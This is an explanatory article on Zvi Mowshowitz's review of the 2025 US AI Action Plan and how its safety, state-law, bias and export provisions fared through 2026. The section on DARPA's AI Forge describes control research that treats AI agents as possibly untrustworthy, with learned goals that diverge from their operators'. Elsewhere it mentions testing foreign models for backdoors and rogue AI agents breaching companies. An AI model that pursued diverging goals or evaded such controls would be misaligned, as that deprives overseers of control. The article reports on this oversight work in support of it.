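# Zvi Mowshowitz's Review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good" (2025)

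## What was the review assessing, and how did it reach its verdict?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* is a long review of *America's AI Action Plan*, the AI strategy that the Trump administration released on 23 July 2025. Mowshowitz published the review in late July on his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of AI. He published it no earlier than 24 July, because he quotes a statement by Democrats in Congress about executive orders "announced yesterday".

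Mowshowitz writes weekly round-ups of AI news and long commentaries on AI policy. In one round-up, *AI #132 Part 2*, he counts himself among "us worried people", who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. He remarks in the review that the most likely winners of an AI race are the AIs. His praise for a document about winning that race therefore surprised some of his readers. The podcast hosts Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova also found the plan "not bad" in their episode *America's New AI Strategy*, and they listed the review as further reading.

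### The plan and its authors

The plan began with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *The AI Action Plan* (2025), the order required his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to submit a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". By July, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio held those posts, and their names appear under the plan's introduction.

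The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, led the work on the plan. It received more than 10,000 public comments, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's charter for a hearing on the plan. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OSTP as a senior adviser in mid-April, did most of the drafting. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said "I personally held the pen" for the vast majority of the process. This mattered because agencies sent in conflicting edits, and whoever keeps the draft decides between them.

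Ball described the sequence more fully to the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein on the podcast *Navigating AI Policy* (2025). A first draft existed by the end of April or early May. Settling with each agency exactly what it would do, given its staff and money, took until July, and Ball found this much harder than writing the draft. He said every agency wanted a mention in every bullet point. Ball left the White House on 11 August, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

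The plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The first has fifteen headings, the second eight and the third seven. Each heading opens with a paragraph or two of argument, followed by a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", most of which name a lead agency. The press announcement, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), puts the total number of actions at "over 90". Their subjects range from water permits for data centers to deepfakes in court, apprenticeships for electricians, and a possible program to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. Ball thinks of the headings as the strategy and the bullets as the plan, meaning the steps the government could take immediately.

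The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) appears under eleven of the thirty headings. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it tests advanced AI models, both American and foreign. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. According to the House Science Committee, Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. He also gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with AI companies and running unclassified evaluations of what models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Because the new name dropped the word "safety," it was unclear in July 2025 how much work the White House wanted the office to do.

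The plan is not law. Ball told Statecraft that it was "more of a report" than an executive order. It consists of "policy recommendations" that vary in strength. Agencies are to "require" some things, but to "explore the need for" or "consider developing" others. On the day of release, Ball explained in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that agencies could take every step over the next one to three years with existing funding and legal authority. The White House therefore did not need Congress to act, but the plan came with no new money, and a recommendation would have no effect until an agency wrote the rule, signed the contract or hired the people. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a legal commentary from the same day, Charlie Bullock (2025) wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies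 did with it.

Three executive orders came out with the plan, and these do instruct agencies:

- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can satisfy the second by disclosing documents such as evaluations.
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" sets up a program to support sales abroad of packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications.
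- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" eases environmental and other approvals, and offers financial support to projects that draw more than 100 megawatts or have at least $500 million from their main sponsor.

### Why worried readers expected worse

Mowshowitz had feared that the plan would do more harm than good, as he says in the review's conclusion. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer from the week of the release, described expectations as "rock bottom" after months of rhetoric in favour of developing AI as fast as possible. Its writer had braced for a plan without even lip service to the risks. There were grounds for this pessimism, since Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit in February that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" the technology. Only weeks before the release, a moratorium on state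 AI laws had also come "dangerously close" to passing, as Mowshowitz put it in *AI #123*, before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill.

### How the review works

Mowshowitz goes through the plan in order. Under each heading, he paraphrases the recommended actions in a numbered list and then comments, sometimes in a word or two ("Bravo" or, on manufacturing, "Okay, sure") and sometimes over several paragraphs. The paraphrases can leave out most of the detail. Under manufacturing, he shortens a bullet that names four agencies and several funding programs and legal authorities, including Title III of the Defense Production Act, to "Invest in it."

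Mowshowitz's paraphrases make a 23-page policy document readable, but they usually omit the name of the responsible agency and occasionally omit qualifications. For example, the White House wants agencies to give staff access to advanced language models "to the maximum extent practicable", which Mowshowitz paraphrases as an unqualified mandate. He quotes proposals in full when he considers them important, such as a recommendation that the Defense Department arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

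He also combines material from five of the plan's headings under two, and he omits one section, "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", which falls between semiconductor manufacturing and workforce training in the plan. Its two actions are new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, with CAISI among the agencies drafting them, and wider use of classified computing. The stated aim is to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Mowshowitz gives no reason for the omission, which may be an oversight. It probably didn't make the review more favorable, since he welcomes most of the other security proposals and would likely have welcomed this one.

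Mowshowitz judges the plan's proposals separately from its rhetoric, and this choice shapes his verdict more than any other. He writes that he did his "absolute best to ignore all the potshots" where they had no direct bearing on the proposals. He stops over the rhetoric once at the start, where the White House promises that winning the AI race "will" bring a golden age. "Not can. Will," he writes, objecting that the opening leaves no room for anything to go wrong. He saves his other remarks on tone for the end.

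Mowshowitz defends this approach. He argues that an official who sees a 90% chance that AI smarter than people turns out well should be taking nearly the same steps now as one who sees a 10% chance, because so little has been done that the easy precautions are worth having on either view. Even someone with no fear of catastrophe needs AI systems that work reliably, and "You can't deploy what you can't rely upon." If that is right, an over-optimistic preamble does little damage so long as the right actions follow it. His argument does require the optimists to ask how to make sure things turn out well, and then do the work. Readers could largely check this from the text of a binding statute, but the plan is a list of recommendations, so it depends on which ones officials choose to pursue, and the plan's tone may affect their choice. His critics on LessWrong attacked this point.

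Mowshowitz uses the executive orders to interpret ambiguous wording in the plan. The plan's language on ideological bias in AI worried him until he read the order that implements it, which applies only to federal purchasing and which he thought companies could easily satisfy. He says he lacks the expertise to judge whether the military proposals are the right measures, and he bases his praise for the plan's attention to detail partly on what people he asked told him.

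Throughout the review, Mowshowitz judges the plan against what this administration could have approved. Near the start he writes that he can hardly picture a much better plan getting through, "given who was doing the approving". He applies this standard to two omissions he calls glaring. The energy section has nothing on wind or solar power, and the workforce section has nothing on skilled immigration, which he regards as one of the biggest levers the country has. In both cases he adds that the drafters lacked the influence to change White House policy, and neither omission lowers his overall verdict. He restated this standard in the comments on LessWrong, where a critic replied that a plan could be the best on offer from a given government and still be terrible.

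### The verdict

Mowshowitz's verdict of "pretty good" combines three judgments that he doesn't set out separately. He thought the plan was better than he had expected and better than having no plan, but not enough to meet the danger.

Mowshowitz is emphatic that the plan beat expectations, calling it "a far better plan than I expected", with many good ideas he had not seen coming, several of them on safety. Of the three answers, this is the easiest to accept but the least informative about the plan, because expectations were low and a plan that exceeds them can still do harm.

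Mowshowitz writes in his conclusion that "insufficient but helpful is the theme here," and he warns that the plan doesn't put the country "on a path to survive". His usual complaint is that a proposal points in the right direction but is too weak to achieve its aim. For example, the plan recommends that the intelligence agencies publish a standard on AI assurance. He asks whether anyone would follow it, and notes how small such a step looks to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by about 2028. The plan does not mention AGI or the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Mowshowitz finds it worrying that the people who wrote it did not think the most important concerns worth naming.

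The remaining claim, that the plan is "net helpful", matters most because it is the only one of the three that could justify being glad the plan exists. Mowshowitz bases it on his combined judgments of the individual proposals. He approves of most, is lukewarm about a fair number (retraining programs are "cheap to try, sure, why not"), and thinks a few are confused or mistaken, such as the "full-stack" export packages. Only the language on political bias and the pressure on states that regulate AI seriously concern him. He never estimates how much each proposal matters, so a research program on how AI models work and a faster permit for a data center are both just listed as good things.

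Mowshowitz's verdict is favorable partly because of a premise he states only in passing, when he explains why both people who worry about AI and people who don't liked the plan. He writes that the worried have accepted that "we are stuck for now within an adversarial race" with China. Accepting that premise, nearly everyone wants more American chips, power stations and data centers, and the safety provisions are an added benefit. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger, and that it could still be slowed, would have to count much of the second pillar against the plan.

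## Which safety provisions surprised the review, and what became of them?

Most of the plan's safety provisions come under five of its thirty headings: research into how models work, the science of evaluation, national security testing, biosecurity, and incident response. They contain 18 of the 90-odd recommended actions, and CAISI has a role under each. Mowshowitz welcomed all five, though he thought several were too weak. By late 2026 agencies had started on most of this work but were moving slowly, and CAISI had no permanent director.

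### Interpretability, control and robustness

The White House asks for three kinds of research under this heading. Interpretability research tries to establish what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs. Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system doing what its operators intend. Adversarial robustness research looks for ways to keep a system working properly when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail.

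The White House justifies these provisions on military grounds. Engineers know roughly how a language model works but often cannot explain a particular output, so they struggle to predict what the model will do next. That makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. To address this, the plan proposes a research program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), priority for these subjects in the next national AI research strategy, and a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

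Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised to see this here at all", and added only "I will say no more." Later in the review, he says he thinks the plan, which never mentions AGI, was written to prepare for it as well as possible "without explaining that it is doing this", which might be why it includes such research. People who fear losing control of AI also want this research, because it might expose a model whose goals differ from its developers' and help contain it. The military rationale could still matter, because it affects which problems get funded.

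The DARPA program now exists, and its research agenda gives Mowshowitz's reading some support. DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced it on 1 June 2026, in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), just over ten months after the plan came out. CAISI is a close partner. The agenda came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. It has 15 research challenges, which the program is to revisit every six months.

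For its agenda, *AI Forge*, DARPA chose problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no quick profit. One interpretability challenge is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision, while many current methods find only features that correlate with it. Another is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. A third is to automate explanations without producing fluent but false ones. The control challenges cover models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help, limits on what AI agents may do, and ways to correct agents while they are running.

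In the control section of its agenda, DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, partly because its learned goals may diverge from what its operators want. One stated aim is to prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The plan contains nothing so direct. DARPA says the agenda drew on conversations with the people who wrote the plan, which suggests they may have had more in mind than they wrote down. But the agenda is a military one, and several of the control challenges require that safeguards not interfere with the mission.

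AI Forge pays for university research through a forum of universities, AI companies and government bodies. Each university may enter one five-page proposal per cycle, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's website. Riverside Research collects the proposals, and a governing council picks some of the teams to pitch and then chooses the winners. Winning teams get 12 months to do the work and are expected to release the results under a permissive open-source license.

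The project budgets are modest. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post, had described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, which would support a small team for a year. The cap included overhead but not computing, which was paid for separately.

Universities were keen, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. But in late August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. A later version of the site, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists nine challenges for a second cycle and says a new schedule will be released on 23 October. It adds a fourth research area, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. One of the new control challenges concerns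 AI systems that do research and development on their own. This version doesn't name any funded projects either. Even a project that began in autumn 2026 would run until autumn 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the program can produce the breakthroughs the White House asked for.

### The science of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The White House presents evaluations mainly as a way to measure performance and reliability, and suggests that regulators explore using them when they apply existing law to AI. The plan has five actions here:

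- guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems for their own purposes
- support for research on how to measure and evaluate models
- meetings at least twice a year between agencies and researchers
- secure testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in realistic settings
- a consortium, convened by the Commerce Department, to develop new measurement methods

Mowshowitz called this "good stuff", but he raised a worry common among safety researchers, that evaluations often end up only helping developers build more capable models. A good test shows developers where a model falls short, and they can then train it to do better. He noted that the plan presents this as a benefit in its fifth action, where the new metrics are meant to "promote development of AI". He didn't object, because the benefit to developers also makes it easier to win support for testing from people who have no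 interest in safety.

Much of this work has gone ahead at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. NIST has a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation, and describes its focus as "AI innovation and adoption". CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI models when the government buys them. NIST has also published guidance on the statistics of testing language models, urging evaluators to state the statistical model they use to analyze their results.

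A draft from late 2026, open for comments to NIST until 22 February 2027, is closer to what worried readers wanted. It covers "uplift", meaning how much an AI system's help improves people's performance on a task. Uplift matters for safety because a model that can recite facts about weapons may or may not make a novice more dangerous. But a company could use much the same method to show customers that its model makes programmers faster, so Mowshowitz's point still applies.

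### Testing frontier models for national security risks

The plan's most important safety provision is probably the one on frontier models, the most capable ones. The White House wants CAISI to work with developers to test whether these models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The argument is that America leads in AI, so its adversaries will soon have models as dangerous as its own are now. CAISI would also examine foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behavior, and agencies would recruit leading AI researchers.

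Mowshowitz responded to this provision with "Eyeball emoji, in a very good way." He thought the list of dangers left out the most important ones but added that "what matters is what we do". He then asked how the government would make sure it could test models before their release, and what it would do if it found something.

The first matters because a late test may not help much. By the time a company withdraws a model from its own servers, people may already have misused it, and the company cannot recall a model at all once anyone can freely download its weights, the numbers that make it work.

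Officials have partly answered this question. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalized a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The testing is voluntary, however, so a company that declines can presumably release its model anyway.

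Mowshowitz's second question has no public answer. The White House had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so outsiders could not check what would happen under it after a bad result. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

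CAISI's official duties do not fill the gap. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties that closely follow the ones Lutnick gave the office in 2025, and doesn't mention any power to delay or block a release. If CAISI found that a model was dangerous, it could tell the company and the rest of the government, but someone else would have to act.

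The page also confirms the office's new name, CAISSI, which is part of a wider rebranding. At the end of September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought AI had a branding problem (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Mowshowitz had remarked that the plan did not mention superintelligence under any name. Fourteen months later, the government's main testing office had the word in its title, but as a synonym for AI, and the office had not expanded its list of dangers to reflect the new term.

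CAISI's funding and staffing are more worrying than its name. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Other staff have left too. The recommendation to recruit leading researchers has had poor results, and a small office is left to test models from some of the richest companies in the world.

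CAISI also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It had been publishing assessments of Chinese models, as the plan recommends. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and CAISI's page still shows one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. General guidance, such as the draft on uplift, has continued to appear, but the public no longer gets findings about individual models, which anyone would need to judge whether the testing works.

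Control of the office has meanwhile been moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts rely on unnamed sources and differ in detail, but both describe a shift towards the White House.

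Critics told the AP they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argued that CAISI could gain influence and perhaps funding. Both outcomes seem possible, and the secrecy about results makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss. Closeness to the president's advisers could help with Mowshowitz's second question, but only if the advisers want to hear warnings, which they can act on in ways that a small standards office cannot.

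### Biosecurity

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers. The White House warns that AI could make it easier for malicious people to create harmful pathogens, and its plan treats these orders as a chance to stop them. Suppliers can screen an order by checking whether the sequence is dangerous and by verifying who the customer is.

The first action would require every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers that do both. Screening costs suppliers money and may drive customers away, but a rule that binds a large group of buyers gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen. The requirement also covers the tools laboratories use to make genetic material themselves. Buyers without federal funding could still use a supplier that doesn't screen.

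The White House also wants real enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Under attestation, buyers take a supplier's word that it screens its orders. Nobody has to check, so buyers may be unable to tell careless suppliers from careful ones.

In the second action, the plan asks OSTP to bring government and industry together to design a way for suppliers to share information about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious. Without such sharing, a suspicious customer turned away by one company can try its competitors, which may never hear of the refusal. The third action, on keeping national security evaluations up to date, repeats one from the section on frontier models word for word.

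Mowshowitz called biosecurity "the biggest practical near term danger". He thought the proposed actions were very helpful but not sufficient ("Oh, hell no"). His paraphrase of the first action omits the sentence on enforcement, which is arguably the strongest part of the section, so a reader who relied on the review would have missed the main difference between this proposal and a system based on trust.

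Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed on 5 May 2025, already required part of this proposal. It told OSTP to revise or replace the Biden administration's 2024 screening framework within 90 days and to include enforcement terms. The plan set no new deadline, and OSTP missed the original one on 3 August, eleven days after the plan came out. The delay matters because agencies cannot properly enforce the funding condition without a current framework that defines adequate screening.

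### AI incident response

In the last of the five provisions, the White House wants to limit the damage to critical services when AI systems fail by adding such failures to existing emergency plans. NIST and CAISI are to work with industry on standards and on equipment that response teams can carry to an incident. The provision also calls for the government's cybersecurity playbooks to cover AI systems and for agencies to encourage people to share information about AI vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz thought these were good first steps but wished the drafters "were thinking even bigger" and preparing for a much wider range of serious incidents.

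NIST took up the work at a workshop on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a slide presentation, opened with text from the plan. Another presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from formal reports of particular incidents to a designated authority. The plan encourages this exchange but does not require companies to make formal reports.

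Later in the year, CAISI issued key practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, according to NIST. These go beyond the plan's concern with failures in critical services, because they cover models that may not have reached any customer yet. They are a step towards the broader preparation Mowshowitz asked for, though companies remain free to ignore them.

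## What did the review criticise, and were its worries borne out?

Mowshowitz's two serious worries about the plan were that federal agencies would use money to stop states from regulating AI, and that a demand for "unbiased" models would become a demand for models that share the White House's politics. Most of his other criticisms were about things the plan left out. Later events have justified his worry about the states, though New York's AI safety law, which he used as a test case, is still due to take effect on schedule.

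### Federal money and state AI laws

In its section on red tape, the White House plan tells agencies that hand out discretionary AI funding to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where a state's rules may make the money less effective. It also tells the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's duties. But it says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation."

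The plan doesn't define "prudent", "burdensome" or "unduly restrictive". On a narrow reading, an agency might refuse to fund a data center in a state whose rules made building one nearly impossible, which is ordinary care with public money. On a broad reading, any law that costs an AI company anything is burdensome, and agencies could use grants to do much of what the failed moratorium would have done by statute. The law firm Pillsbury describes the Senate's 99–1 vote as a vote against penalizing states for enacting AI laws, and withholding grants would penalize them.

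Mowshowitz used New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then a bill awaiting the governor's signature, to distinguish two readings of the proposal. If the White House meant to discourage laws on algorithmic discrimination, or rules that block data centers and power lines, and would leave the RAISE Act alone, he thought the proposal "seems great". If it meant to discourage state AI laws in general, he was worried. Trump had already given some evidence for the second reading by calling at the launch event for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states". Mowshowitz remarked that people who ask for a single standard often want one that requires nothing.

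Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, came much closer to the broad reading. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally interferes with trade between states or that existing federal rules override it. LawAI reads the order as also allowing any other argument the Justice Department can come up with.

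The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for extending internet access. These funds are left over after states have paid to build networks. It told other agencies to see whether they could reserve grants for states that pass no conflicting AI laws, or that promise not to enforce such laws during the funding period, according to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*.

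This goes further than the plan, under which an agency would have to ask whether a state's laws made its funding less effective. The order directed the Commerce Department to explain how differing state laws threaten broadband projects, without first requiring it to determine whether they do.

The funding threat has developed slowly. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge of the program, was due to say by 11 March 2026 how states could spend $21 billion and which of them might lose their share, but it postponed that guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In early September the agency set aside some of the money for homes and businesses that still lacked service, but said further guidance wasn't coming right away, as Neenan reported in *More Non-Deployment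 Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). States were still waiting at the end of that month, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

Fear of losing money doesn't seem to have made legislators drop bills on a large scale, though a threat can have that effect even if no one carries it out. Levy found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were regulating AI more six months after the order, with laws on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators had retreated from broader bills, but largely because governors thought those were too hard on the industry.

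Colorado did weaken its AI law under pressure. The 2024 AI Act, the only state law the order names, required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law based on giving people notice. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. Colorado's law was an acceptable target by Mowshowitz's test, since he had been content for the plan to discourage discrimination bills.

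The RAISE Act has fared better. An early draft of Trump's order criticized California's similar law on frontier models, but the final version dropped those references, according to DLA Piper (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act eight days after the order (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026) and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. But S&P Global reported that the Evans-Langworthy letter added the act to the list of likely federal targets because its reach made New York a "de facto national regulator".

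The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see the reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

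Congress may now be a bigger threat to the act than the executive branch. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, according to Broadband Breakfast. Two of them, risk transparency and incident reporting, are central to New York's law. In November Trahan proposed that state laws more protective than the federal one should survive. Democrats take over the House in January, so that version now has a better chance, but someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

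Mowshowitz wrote that the danger to state laws did not come mainly from the plan, and the order supports him, since Trump wanted a single standard anyway. But the plan is partly to blame, because it had already proposed using federal grants as leverage over the states. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, has since praised the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois in an interview from about June 2026, Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

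### Models free of "ideological bias"

Mowshowitz did not object to removing political language from federal guidance on AI risk, but he worried about the proposal that the government contract only with developers whose models are "free from top-down ideological bias". Somebody has to decide what counts as unbiased, and he thought the Biden administration had already made the mistake of imposing its own answer. If each party demanded its own version, a company might be unable to satisfy both.

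The executive order on "woke AI" reassured Mowshowitz. Its first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. Its second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. He was pleased that the order only bars agencies from buying models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideology, and sets no positive duty of fairness. He was less happy with the second principle, and worried that the White House had not thought through its implications. He thought most models lean mildly center-left because of the text they learn from, so forbidding developers to tilt them would leave that lean in place.

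But compliance looked easy, because a company can meet that principle by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model. The order tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, makes exceptions for national security systems, and allows for technical limits. Mowshowitz expected no change in what the government bought. He thought trouble would require another order or a clear overreach, such as stretching "truthful" to cover the administration's views on transgender people. Democrats in Congress read the order as a warning to AI companies to adopt Trump's ideology "or pay the price", and he thought that fear was reasonable.

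A serious purchasing dispute did follow, but it had a different cause. The Defense Department, now renamed the Department of War, declared the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a disagreement over limits Anthropic had set on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ball told Cognitive Revolution that the department was winding down its use of Anthropic's models while other agencies kept using them, and that the case was before a federal appeals court. He called the designation an unforced error and said he would have resigned over it.

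None of this contradicts Mowshowitz's prediction, which was about the "woke AI" order. But it suggests that his view of the danger was too narrow, because the government can put heavy pressure on a developer through its purchasing without any rule about ideology.

### Chips and the "full-stack" package

Mowshowitz was pleased with the plan's sections on export controls, partly because the administration had just shown it was willing to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. He especially liked the detail of the enforcement proposals. The White House wants to explore using location verification features in advanced chips, which could expose smuggling. It also wants more monitoring of buyers in countries where smugglers are likely to divert chips, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules cover the major systems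 but not many of their parts.

These enforcement measures catch people who break the rules, but they don't settle which chips American companies may legally sell to China, a question Mowshowitz said the plan "largely sidesteps". His praise for enforcement is separate from his objection to H20 sales, since a government can enforce a limit strictly and still raise it.

Washington has since eased its chip controls, but sales have been limited partly because the Chinese government restricted purchases of American chips. Cognitive Revolution lists these restrictions among the developments that surprised Ball. They meant that the easing strengthened Chinese AI developers less than it could have, though they don't make the American offer, which Mowshowitz had objected to, any wiser.

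Mowshowitz thought the "full-stack" export package rested on a confusion, because chips and models are separate products. American chips can run Chinese models, and a customer abroad can use an American model running on chips somewhere else. If the package only meant selling chips to allies under agreed security rules, he did not object to the principle. But the plan left open who counts as an ally, how many chips to sell them and on what conditions.

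The administration later did more to undermine the idea than Mowshowitz's criticism had. In 2026 it imposed export controls on frontier models for all non-Americans, with about 90 minutes' notice, according to Ball. Ball had spent months assuring foreign officials that Washington would not turn off the models in anger, and he said the controls confirmed their fears. Foreign buyers now have a reason to avoid depending on American models, even if the package is good.

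### What the drafters left out

Mowshowitz mostly objected to what the plan left out. The White House favours "dispatchable" power, which operators can call on when needed, along with new sources such as enhanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion. He supported all of these but doubted they would arrive in time. Regulators had 18 months to rewrite the rules for nuclear plants, and he expected AI to need much more power soon. Solar power and batteries could fill part of the gap, and he thought leaving them out gave China an advantage.

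He also suspected that the plan's grid policy meant connecting existing power plants and building too few new ones. Ball said that by mid-2026 the administration was doing "really amazing stuff" on nuclear power, and federal regulators were about to speed up grid connections for very large users. Faster connections help a data center open sooner, but they add no generating capacity.

Mowshowitz doubted that new workforce training programs would succeed where similar ones had failed. He wanted more skilled immigration, which he argued would also create opportunities for American workers. He also asked how the White House could promise to invest in new approaches to AI while making "giant cuts" to university research. He was right to connect the two, since universities train AI researchers and do much of the basic research.

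He also found measures outside the safety provisions too weak. He wanted a much bigger push on chip factories, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had already shown that it could build them in America. He doubted that a new center for sharing information about AI security threats would make much difference. He regretted that the plan's approach to international bodies was to "promote innovation" and did not mention safety. He argued that a country in a race may accept some risk at home, but that international standards are meant to stop everyone from cutting corners at once.

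The plan asks NTIA to help persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mowshowitz thought this might be a mistake in itself. He believed most small firms would do better with closed models because those are more capable. He also feared that a firm steered away from OpenAI or Google might end up with a Chinese model, since China is more competitive in open models. He wasn't sure whether the drafters meant to favour open models or just to encourage AI use, but the text mentions only open models.

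The plan has an answer to the first objection. Many businesses hold data too sensitive to send to an outside company, but they can run an open model on their own machines. A weaker open model may be the only kind they can use. Ball now has doubts too, and told Cognitive Revolution that he is a "spiritual supporter" of open models but finds their economics and security implications "pretty rough". He expects them to lag for some time.

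### The silence on AGI

Mowshowitz saw no contradiction in the AI Action Plan describing AI as a new industrial revolution while leaving out AGI, because AI could transform the economy without matching people at everything. His claim that the plan's authors were quietly preparing for AGI anyway is harder to judge.

The plan's text gives his claim some support. The White House promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", asks for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and justifies its most secure data centers partly by the "vastly expanded capabilities" that AI may have in future. But any government would want to protect its secrets and watch its rivals, which could also explain each of these, so the text alone makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

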